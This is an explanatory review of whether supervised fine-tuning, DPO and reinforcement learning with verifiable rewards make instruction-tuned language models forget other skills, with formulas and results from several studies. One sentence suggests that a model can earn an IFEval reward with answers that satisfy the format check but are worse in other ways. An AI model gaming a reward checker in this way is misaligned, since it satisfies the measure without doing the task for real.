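# Whether reinforcement learning and preference tuning make instruction-tuned language models forget other skills

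## The three training methods and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier abilities as it learns something new. McCloskey and Cohen described it in small networks in 1989, and large language models show it too. A developer who trains a chatbot on chemistry questions may find that it answers them better but writes worse code, or no longer keeps to a user's word limit. How much a model forgets seems to depend a good deal on the training method, and three methods dominate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on fixed pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, and an automatic check determines which ones are rewarded.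 Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, and Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, both found that models lose fewer of their old skills with reinforcement learning than with SFT. Researchers agree less about why this happens and how much of the difference is due to the method itself.

### How an instruction-tuned model comes about

Language models start out as pretrained base models, which have been trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. A base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a string of dated notices. Tülu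 3 405B, from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Tülu 3 is an instruction-tuned model, meaning its developers trained a base model to answer requests.

That extra training usually comes in stages. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT. By Lambert's account, OpenAI began with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples. It then used 33,000 prompts to build a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would rate higher, and finished with reinforcement learning against that model on 31,000 prompts. Training on judgements of which answer is better is called preference tuning, whether it uses a reward model, as here, or works directly on the pairs of answers. The Tülu 3 team used about a million examples for SFT and about a million preference pairs, then added a short RLVR run on some 10,000 prompts to improve skills such as mathematics.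 For its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek started with SFT on at least 100,000 reasoning samples, followed by a long stretch of RLVR. It then did SFT again on about 800,000 answers and finished with reinforcement learning that mixed verifiable rewards with learned ones.

A company may train an instruction-tuned model further so that it calls the company's own software tools correctly, or a lab may want higher mathematics scores. Shenfeld and colleagues also consider future models that keep learning throughout their deployment. Each extra round of training changes weights that older skills also depend on. To measure any loss of those skills, researchers compare the trained model with the starting model, meaning the model as it was before the training under study. Shenfeld and colleagues call their starting model the "base model", although the one in their language experiments, Alibaba's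 Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT minimises the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its example answer in the dataset $D$, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The model with its current weights $\theta$ is $\pi_\theta$, so $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the example's next token. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, here over the dataset. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model hardest toward example tokens to which it gives low probability. Lambert explains that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model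 learns to answer users rather than imitate them.

The formula treats the example answer as correct without checking it, and it gives no credit to a different answer that is equally correct. The examples may come from people, a stronger model, or the model itself. In the main SFT runs of Chen and colleagues, they came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a far larger model than the ones being trained, which had at most 8 billion parameters.

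### Direct preference optimisation

Good example answers are expensive. It is often easier to ask people which of two answers they like better, and that was the starting point for Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The established way to use such judgements was the InstructGPT way, with a reward model and then reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found a loss that needs neither:

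$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The better answer is $y_w$ and the worse one is $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of a model, normally the starting model, whose weights stay fixed during training. $h(x,y)$ is positive if the model in training gives answer $y$ a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method ties the trained model to the reference model.

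The loss follows from the older method's goal, which is to make the reward high while keeping the model near the reference, with $\beta$ as the price of moving away. The model that does best on this goal has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

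$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Rafailov and colleagues then use a standard statistical model called Bradley–Terry, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. This leaves the DPO loss, in which the language model itself serves as the reward model.

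Before training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. The loss falls to 0.626. It falls to the same value if the better answer drops to half its old probability and the worse one to an eighth, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely. Some developers add an ordinary SFT term to keep the preferred text likely. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists this fix among the tools for controlling drift. DPO also gives each pair a weight that falls as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, so the updates shrink.

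### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

RLVR replaces human judgement with a checker. In the simplest version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* writes out formally, the reward is 1 if the checker finds the model's answer equivalent to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The objective, as Chen and colleagues give it, is to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

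where $r(x,y)$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and KL measures how far the trained model has moved from it. The small print under the $\mathbb{E}$ matters most: the answers $y$ come from $\pi_\theta$, the model in training.

The KL penalty is optional. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their main runs, while Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty. According to Lambert's lecture, many recent recipes have also dropped it, including those for the models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. The training objective for an RLVR model therefore may not include anything that keeps the model close to where it started.

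DeepSeek introduced the usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for a mathematics model. GRPO has the model write a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the rest. The score is called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a model gives eight answers to one question, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, so training shifts probability within the group from the wrong answers to the correct ones.

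The figure of 0.433 comes from dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Software that divides by one less than the group size gets 0.463, and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) mentions this difference, along with the small constant added to the denominator of the advantage. The constant prevents division of zero by zero when all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from that question.

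A correct answer has a large effect when the model nearly always fails the question. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65. Some researchers see this as a bias, and Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that does not divide by the standard deviation. In the worked example, Dr. GRPO would give each correct answer an advantage of +0.75 and each incorrect answer −0.25.

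The advantages then enter the full GRPO objective, to which token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes

$$s_{i,t}=\begin{cases}A_i\,\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i\ge 0\\ A_i\,\max(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i<0\end{cases}$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group, and subtracts the optional KL penalty:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{mean}_{i}\,\operatorname{mean}_{t}\,s_{i,t}\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

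The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current model's probability for token $t$ divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, so it equals 1 until the first update. The limits $1+\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ take away the incentive to change a token's probability too far on one batch of answers. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20 per cent in a correct answer or fallen by 20 per cent in a wrong one. All tokens of an answer share one advantage, so a faulty step in a correct answer is rewarded along with the rest.

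### On-policy and off-policy data

Shenfeld and colleagues point out two differences between the SFT and reinforcement learning losses. Reinforcement learning uses answers generated by the model being trained, while SFT uses answers from an outside source. Reinforcement learning also gives wrong answers a negative weight, which lowers their probability, and SFT has no equivalent. Much of the later argument about forgetting is over which of these differences matters.

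In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model being trained. Data are on-policy if the model wrote them in its current state, and off-policy if they came from another source or an earlier version of the model. Data can be off-policy to different degrees. Chen and colleagues trained fully on-policy by having the model write five answers per prompt and updating the weights immediately. Larger systems often make several updates from one batch of answers, or let the machines that write answers run slightly behind the machines that update weights, so Lambert calls most reinforcement learning slightly off-policy in practice. Answers are further off-policy when the model writes them only at the start of each pass through the data, and further still when the starting model writes them all once before training. Another model's answers are off-policy from the first step.

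DPO is off-policy by default because its preference pairs are fixed. Lambert nevertheless describes the Tülu 3 pairs as on-policy data. The label fits in the sense that such answers come from a recent version of the model being trained, but they stay the same as DPO updates the model's weights.

### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible answers $y$,

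$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and otherwise its value can depend on the order in which they are compared. For example, suppose a question has two acceptable answers and the starting model gives each half the time, while the trained model gives one 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Then KL(starting ‖ trained) is 0.51 and KL(trained ‖ starting) is 0.37. If further training moves the split to 99 per cent and 1 per cent, the figures become 1.61 and 0.64. KL(starting ‖ trained) can grow without limit as the neglected answer's probability approaches zero, because the starting model still gives that answer half the time. KL(trained ‖ starting) can never exceed 0.69 in this example, because it is averaged over the trained model's answers, which rarely include the neglected one.

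Real models have too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers estimate the KL divergence from samples. They draw answers from the distribution to the left of the bars, compute each answer's log-probability under both models, and average the differences. KL(starting ‖ trained) therefore needs answers from the starting model, and it is large when the trained model has become unlikely to produce them. KL(trained ‖ starting) needs answers from the trained model, and it is large when the starting model would rarely produce them.

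Many papers call one direction of KL divergence "forward" and the other "reverse", but they apply these names to different pairs of distributions, so two papers that report "reverse KL" can have measured different things. Chen and colleagues use "forward" for KL(optimal ‖ trained) and "reverse" for KL(trained ‖ optimal), where "optimal" is the ideal distribution that training aims at. In an appendix they use KL(starting ‖ trained), which compares a different pair. Lambert's lecture applies "reverse KL" both to KL(trained ‖ reference), the penalty in the objective, and to KL(trained ‖ optimal). Shenfeld and colleagues use neither word for their central measurement. They describe it as the divergence "between" two models, and only the formula shows that they mean KL(starting ‖ trained). The pairs that include an optimal distribution are used mostly in theory, where SFT and penalised reinforcement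 learning can be treated as minimising KL in opposite directions.

### Gain and drop

The simplest way to measure forgetting is to test the model before and after. Chen and colleagues define two numbers. Write $\mathrm{Acc}(\pi,\mathcal{T})$ for the share of task $\mathcal{T}$ that model $\pi$ gets right, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\pi_T$ for the model after $T$ training steps. Then

$$\text{gain}=\mathrm{Acc}(\pi_T,\mathcal{T})-\mathrm{Acc}(\pi_0,\mathcal{T})$$

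$$\text{drop}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(\mathrm{Acc}(\pi_0,\mathcal{T}'_j)-\mathrm{Acc}(\pi_T,\mathcal{T}'_j)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the trained task and $\mathcal{T}'_1,\dots,\mathcal{T}'_M$ are $M$ other tasks. A large gain is good, and so is a small drop. A negative drop means that the model improved on the other tasks on average.

An average can hide a large loss on one task. If a model scores 60, 70 and 50 per cent on three other tasks before training and 58, 72 and 41 afterwards, its average falls by 3 points, but its score on the third task falls by 9. The measured drop also depends on which tasks are tested. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests because other researchers had found that fine-tuning often weakens safety behaviour. A study without such tests could report a smaller drop for the same model.

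Comparing how much methods forget is fair only if they have learned the new task about equally well, since a model that has barely changed has had little chance to forget. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models per method under different settings and plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on the old ones. They then traced each method's best trade-offs, where higher accuracy on one came only with lower accuracy on the other. This makes it possible to compare methods at the same level of new learning, and a badly chosen learning rate affects the result less.

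Studies that train on several tasks in a row tend to use another measure. Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* describes an experiment with seven visual question-answering datasets that measured forgetting as the model's final accuracy on each task minus its best accuracy on that task at any point in the sequence. This can give a result with the opposite sign to a comparison with the starting model. For example, a model that starts at 40 per cent on a task, reaches 80 after training on it, and falls to 60 while learning the next one has lost 20 points from its best but is still 20 points above where it started.

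### Forgetting, generalisation and transfer

Testing a model on something outside its training data can address three different questions: whether it has lost old skills, whether it can handle harder or altered versions of the task it trained on, and whether its new skill carries over to other domains. People easily cite an answer to one of these questions as if it settled another.

Chu and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Lambert's lecture summarises, tested a model on altered versions of the tasks it was trained on. In a card game, the model had to reach 24 by arithmetic on four cards. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A navigation task switched from compass directions in training to left and right in the test. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the switched navigation task from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while SFT lowered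 it from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent. Many people cite this work as evidence about generalisation, but the fall under SFT is also evidence of forgetting, because the starting model could already do the switched task. Neither task measures whether the model can still write code as well as before.

Transfer is a rise in score on an out-of-domain task, meaning a task of a different kind from the training task, as when a model trained on mathematics gets better at programming. A fall counts as forgetting if the starting model could do the task. The average drop combines the two, so a 10-point rise in programming and a 10-point fall in instruction following average to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues say that earlier comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning looked at generalisation and transfer but not forgetting.

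The term "forgetting" is also ambiguous. An accuracy test measures only how a model performs, so a lower score could mean that training erased an ability or just made the model less likely to use it.

### Why the starting model matters

Some experiments skip instruction tuning and train a base model directly. Lambert shows one such run, which applied GRPO to OLMo-2-7B without SFT beforehand. These experiments provide less evidence about what an instruction-tuned model could forget.

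The skills most at risk are often those a model learned from instruction tuning, such as following a format, refusing a dangerous request or holding a conversation. A base model has little of these skills, so further training has little to damage. Almost any training on questions and answers also teaches a base model to answer questions, which can raise its scores on unrelated tests. For example, the same SFT on mathematics might raise a base model's score on a test of instruction following from 20 to 30 per cent and lower an instruction-tuned model's score from 75 to 50. Only the second result would show forgetting. Base models can still provide evidence about abilities that come from pretraining, especially factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues started from four instruction-tuned models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so their results are directly relevant to the question.

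### The recurring benchmarks

Six tests come up again and again in this research, some as the trained task and some as the old skills to protect:

- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas.
- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to college physics.
- MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions and runs tests on the code.
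- HellaSwag describes an everyday situation and asks which of four continuations is the sensible one.
- TruthfulQA asks questions to which many people give a false answer, to see whether the model repeats the misconception.

Benchmarks vary in how small a loss they can detect. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points, and the sampling error for a model that solves half of them is about 4 points. Chen and colleagues used an MMLU test set of 2,042 questions, which reduces the error to about 1 point. The answer format can matter as much as the number of questions. Chen and colleagues prompted the model to reason first and then end with a set phrase naming the option, so a model that no longer follows the requested format may lose points on questions it can still answer correctly.

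## Direct comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The most direct test of whether the training method matters is to train two copies of one instruction-tuned model on the same task, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning, and then test both on other tasks. Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues did this, and both found that the SFT copies lost far more of their old skills. Chen and colleagues covered many combinations of model and task, with few training settings for each. Shenfeld and colleagues tried dozens of settings on a single language model, so their comparison is narrower, but a badly chosen learning rate is less likely to explain the result.

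### Four models and three tasks

Chen and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained each model separately on IFEval-style instructions, on MMLU questions and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines a list of numbers, using each only once, to reach a target. Given 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, it could answer 3 × 7 + 25. The training sets held between 10,000 and 13,000 prompts. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, on MATH, and on the safety tests WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The drop in score is the average over these five tests.

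Chen and colleagues compared three training methods for every combination of model and task. In SFT, the model learned to reproduce correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In Self-SFT, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt before training, then learned to reproduce the correct ones. In GRPO, the model wrote five new answers each time a prompt came up, and learned from both the correct and the incorrect ones. Self-SFT is a useful middle case because it trains on the model's own answers, as GRPO does, but those answers stay fixed while the model changes, as in SFT.

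For the two larger models, the gains and drops in percentage points were as follows. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Starting model (instruction-tuned) | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
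| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The clearest comparison is Qwen trained on MMLU. SFT and GRPO improved its MMLU score by about the same amount, but SFT lowered its performance on other tasks by 14.6 points, while GRPO barely lowered it.

The IFEval results are harder to interpret because SFT gained about 7 points more than GRPO on both models, and some of its extra loss could come from the extra learning. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reports a rerun that makes this unlikely to be the main reason. It repeated the IFEval and MMLU comparisons on the two Llama models, with three random seeds each. On IFEval with the 8B model, SFT gained 22.6 points and lost 25.9, while GRPO gained 21.4 and lost only 2.0. These SFT runs used the learning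 rate in Chen and colleagues' released script, which for the 8B model is ten times the one in their appendix. Joshi and colleagues found that a lower rate with smaller batches removes most of the loss.

Countdown is the least evenly matched comparison, although it looks like GRPO's best result. Joshi and colleagues left it out of their rerun because the released SFT examples contain no reasoning. SFT therefore taught the model to give an equation immediately, while GRPO let it work through the puzzle first. That probably explains part of SFT's small gain, and a habit of answering without reasoning could also hurt the model on MATH.

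For the two smaller models, the drops in all three arms were:

| Starting model (instruction-tuned) | Trained task | SFT drop | Self-SFT drop | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
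| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

On IFEval, training a model on its own answers (Self-SFT) caused less forgetting than SFT on the 70B model's answers, but in three of these six rows it caused more. Examples in the model's own style are therefore not enough to explain why the GRPO models forget less.

Across all twelve combinations of model and task, the models lost an average of 23 points after SFT on the 70B model's answers and half a point after GRPO. The smallest drop under SFT was 5.6 points, and the largest under GRPO was 3.4. The Llama models lost about 30 points on average under SFT and the Qwen models about 16, so a study that used only Qwen would have found a smaller gap between the two methods.

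Reinforcement learning also caused some losses, mostly after training on IFEval. GRPO's two largest drops, 3.4 and 1.6 points, both came from training Llama models on IFEval. Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not score answers against others in a group. Llama 8B lost 7.7 points after REINFORCE training on IFEval, more than Qwen 7B lost after SFT on the same task. One possible reason for these losses is that an IFEval checker tests only the form of an answer, so a model can earn the reward with answers that are worse in other ways.

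### Conversation and safety

Most of the tests used to compute the average drop have a checkable right answer, but people also use chat models for tasks without one. Chen and colleagues therefore tested their larger models on AlpacaEval as well, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's reply to GPT-4's.

| Starting model (instruction-tuned) | Win rate before training | Trained task | After SFT | After GRPO |
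|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | IFEval | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | MMLU | 11.6% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | Countdown | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.5% | IFEval | 22.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.5% | MMLU | 19.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.5% | Countdown | 0.4% | 34.6% |

The largest drop under GRPO is 1.9 points. The Countdown figures for SFT are so low that loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain them. The model has more likely stopped writing normal replies after two passes over training data that taught it to write bare equations. That would be just as bad for a user, though it might be much easier to fix.

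The evidence on safety is more limited. In their main results, Chen and colleagues report the safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, only as part of a five-test average. GRPO's average changes are near zero, which makes a collapse in safety behaviour unlikely, but small gains on the other tests could still offset a moderate loss.

Joshi and colleagues report two safety tests separately for an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B. After SFT on chemistry questions, its score on WildJailbreak, which uses prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, fell from 21.5 to 18.0 per cent. Its score on WildGuardTest, which tests refusal of harmful requests, fell from 77.2 to 75.1 per cent. After SFT on American bar exam questions, the scores fell further, to 10.7 and 65.2 per cent, even though Joshi and colleagues had considered existing skills when choosing the training settings. They did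 not train a model with reinforcement learning for comparison, so their results show that SFT can weaken safety behaviour, but not whether RLVR would have preserved it.

### Comparing the best trade-offs

Chen and colleagues list one learning rate per model. As a partial check on that choice, they trained Self-SFT models at one-tenth of that rate. These models forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the trained task, even after ten passes over the data instead of two.

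Shenfeld and colleagues tried far more settings and compared the best trade-offs of each method, known as its Pareto frontier. Suppose a researcher trains four SFT models with different settings, and their accuracies on the new task and on the old tasks come out as follows:

| SFT run | New task | Old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 64% |
| B | 55% | 62% |
| C | 54% | 57% |
| D | 60% | 50% |

Run B is better than run C on both the new task and the old ones, so the frontier consists of runs A, B and D. Suppose a reinforcement learning run scores 55 per cent on the new task and 64 on the old ones. It scores 14 points higher than run D on the old tasks, but run D also learned more of the new one. Compared with run B, which learned exactly as much, its advantage on the old tasks is only 2 points. A researcher who had trained only run D would have blamed SFT for a loss that came mostly from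 the settings.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and ToolAlpaca, where the model must call the right software tool with the right inputs. They used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. For the SFT answers in mathematics, they sampled DeepSeek R1 up to 16 times per problem and kept one correct solution, which they found for 96 per cent of the problems. The chemistry answers came from GPT-4o. They tested the model's old skills on IFEval, MMLU, HumanEval, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

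The listed settings give 80 combinations for SFT (five learning rates, four batch sizes, two schedules, and one or two passes over the data) but only 10 for reinforcement learning. This imbalance should favour SFT, since more attempts give it more chances of a lucky result on the frontier. Reinforcement learning had a different advantage, with 64 answers per prompt where Chen and colleagues used five. It ran without a KL penalty.

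On all three tasks, reinforcement learning kept accuracy on the old tests nearly flat as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT did worst on mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp fall on the old tests. This may be partly because R1's long solutions are probably very unlike anything the 3B model would write. On chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old ability while their new-task accuracy was modest, then lost it quickly as that accuracy approached its highest levels. So on those two tasks, reinforcement learning has less of an advantage for a developer who is content with part of the improvement.

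Shenfeld and colleagues fitted each exponential curve to all models within 2 accuracy points of the frontier, so the plotted curves only approximate the best trade-offs. This matters little because supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were far apart at high accuracy on the new task.

This is good evidence that the reinforcement learning models did not keep their old skills just by learning less, but it does not establish why they kept them. Both groups concluded from further experiments that on-policy data was the reason. Shenfeld and colleagues also report that the amount of forgetting correlates with KL(starting ‖ trained) on the new task.

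They also looked for signs that the damage went deeper than answer format. They gave the starting model and the trained models random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training, and checked whether paragraphs that were close together in the starting model's internal representations stayed close together in the trained models'. On their scale, where 1 means no change, a reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. SFT had evidently changed how the model processes ordinary text, although this does not prove that the model has lost an ability.

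*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text, when it was trained to classify pictures. The model forgot little with GRPO at any learning rate or training length, while the amount it forgot with SFT depended heavily on both.

### Larger models, longer training and broader tasks

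The largest model that either group trained with reinforcement learning has 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of commercial chatbots. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the SFT half of their chemistry experiment on Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models began with better general skills, but their scores on the old tests still fell substantially when they were trained to high chemistry accuracy. Without reinforcement learning runs at 14 billion parameters, though, the experiment can't show whether the gap between the methods grows or shrinks with model size. Chen and colleagues used different learning rates for their small and large models, so their results don't show this either.

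The training was also short. At Chen and colleagues' batch sizes, two passes over the SFT data take roughly 200 weight updates for IFEval and MMLU, and about 300 for Countdown. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their reinforcement learning models for one pass. A drop of half a point is hard to tell from zero in tests of this size, but such drops could add up if a developer trained for many times as long or ran several rounds in a row.

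Each model learned one narrow task, whereas developers often train on mathematics, code and instruction following together. A mixture might protect old skills by giving the model practice in them, or training on one skill might weaken another. An experiment with a single task cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Preference tuning is almost absent from both studies. The closest example is a chemistry training run in which Shenfeld and colleagues used SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model. They trained the model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, all from outside the model itself, and it forgot about as much as the SFT models did. The pairs were labeled by correctness rather than human preference.

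## Experiments on preference tuning

Well before RLVR became common, researchers knew that preference tuning could weaken a model's other skills. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the pretrained base model that OpenAI started from. But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including HellaSwag, a test of French-to-English translation, and SQuAD and DROP, which both ask questions about a passage of text. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss of performance an alignment tax.

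"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older relative of GRPO. Alongside the updates that raised the reward, the training included updates that raised the probability of text from the pretraining data. This greatly reduced the drops in benchmark scores relative to GPT-3, and people liked the answers just as much. The comparison with GPT-3 covers supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much an already instruction-tuned model loses through preference tuning alone.

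### CapTrack

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) started from seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 and 80 billion parameters. They trained each one on legal or medical data with SFT, with DPO, or with SFT followed by DPO. The SFT sets had 60,000 examples and the DPO sets 126,000 pairs, and both included a good deal of general-purpose data. They trained for one pass over each set.

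Thede and colleagues also tested for more than right answers. They drew on 28 existing benchmarks and sorted the results into three groups:

- What a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and working in several languages.
- What it does by default, such as refusing or answering, how much information it gives, and how long its replies are.
- How reliably it executes instructions, such as output formats, tool calls, and commitments from earlier in a conversation.

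The figures are relative changes, not percentage points. A fall from 50 to 45 per cent correct counts as −10%, while a fall from 80 to 75 per cent counts as −6.25%. A model with high starting scores therefore looks steadier than a weaker one that loses the same number of points, and the figures can't be compared directly with the drops that Chen and colleagues measured.

On average, SFT lowered the scores by 12.66% and DPO by 2.43%. The SFT runs used a learning rate five times as high as the DPO runs, so Thede and colleagues also compared the two methods using the same number of training samples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size. DPO then lowered the scores by 2.71% on average, still far less than SFT did.

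The scores on the trained domains, which come from the main runs, give little support to the idea that DPO looks good on this measure only because it taught the models less. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the seven models improved by an average of 4.3% with DPO and 2.3% with SFT. The medical results depend on the test, and each method seems to have taught what its own data contained. SFT gained more at classifying causal claims in research abstracts. On patients' questions, a judge model preferred the DPO models' replies to the starting models' replies 69% to 89% of the time, compared with 9% to 42% for the SFT models' replies.

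The data also limit what the matched comparison can prove. It equalised the amount and domain of the training data, but the SFT and DPO models learned from different answers. The medical SFT set, for example, included flashcards and classification exercises, which could teach a model to write short replies under almost any training method. The DPO settings also list an "RPO α" of 0.2, which in common training software adds a small SFT term on the preferred answer. So CapTrack is good evidence that DPO as developers run it changes a model less than SFT does, but weaker evidence that the DPO loss is the reason. Shenfeld and colleagues also found as much forgetting with SimPO as with SFT, which weakens that explanation further.

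### What the models lost

Some losses were larger than the average. After training on legal data, one Qwen 3 model with 80 billion parameters scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. Testing on only the two usual benchmarks would have missed this loss.

Among the abilities the models could show when prompted well, multilingual ability declined most, by up to around 9% under DPO and 29.4% under SFT, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. DPO also made models somewhat less likely to refuse unsafe requests. On the legal data, the refusal score fell by 7.1% for Llama and 1.1% for Qwen. Reasoning declined less, falling by 1.2% for Llama under DPO and 8.2% under SFT.

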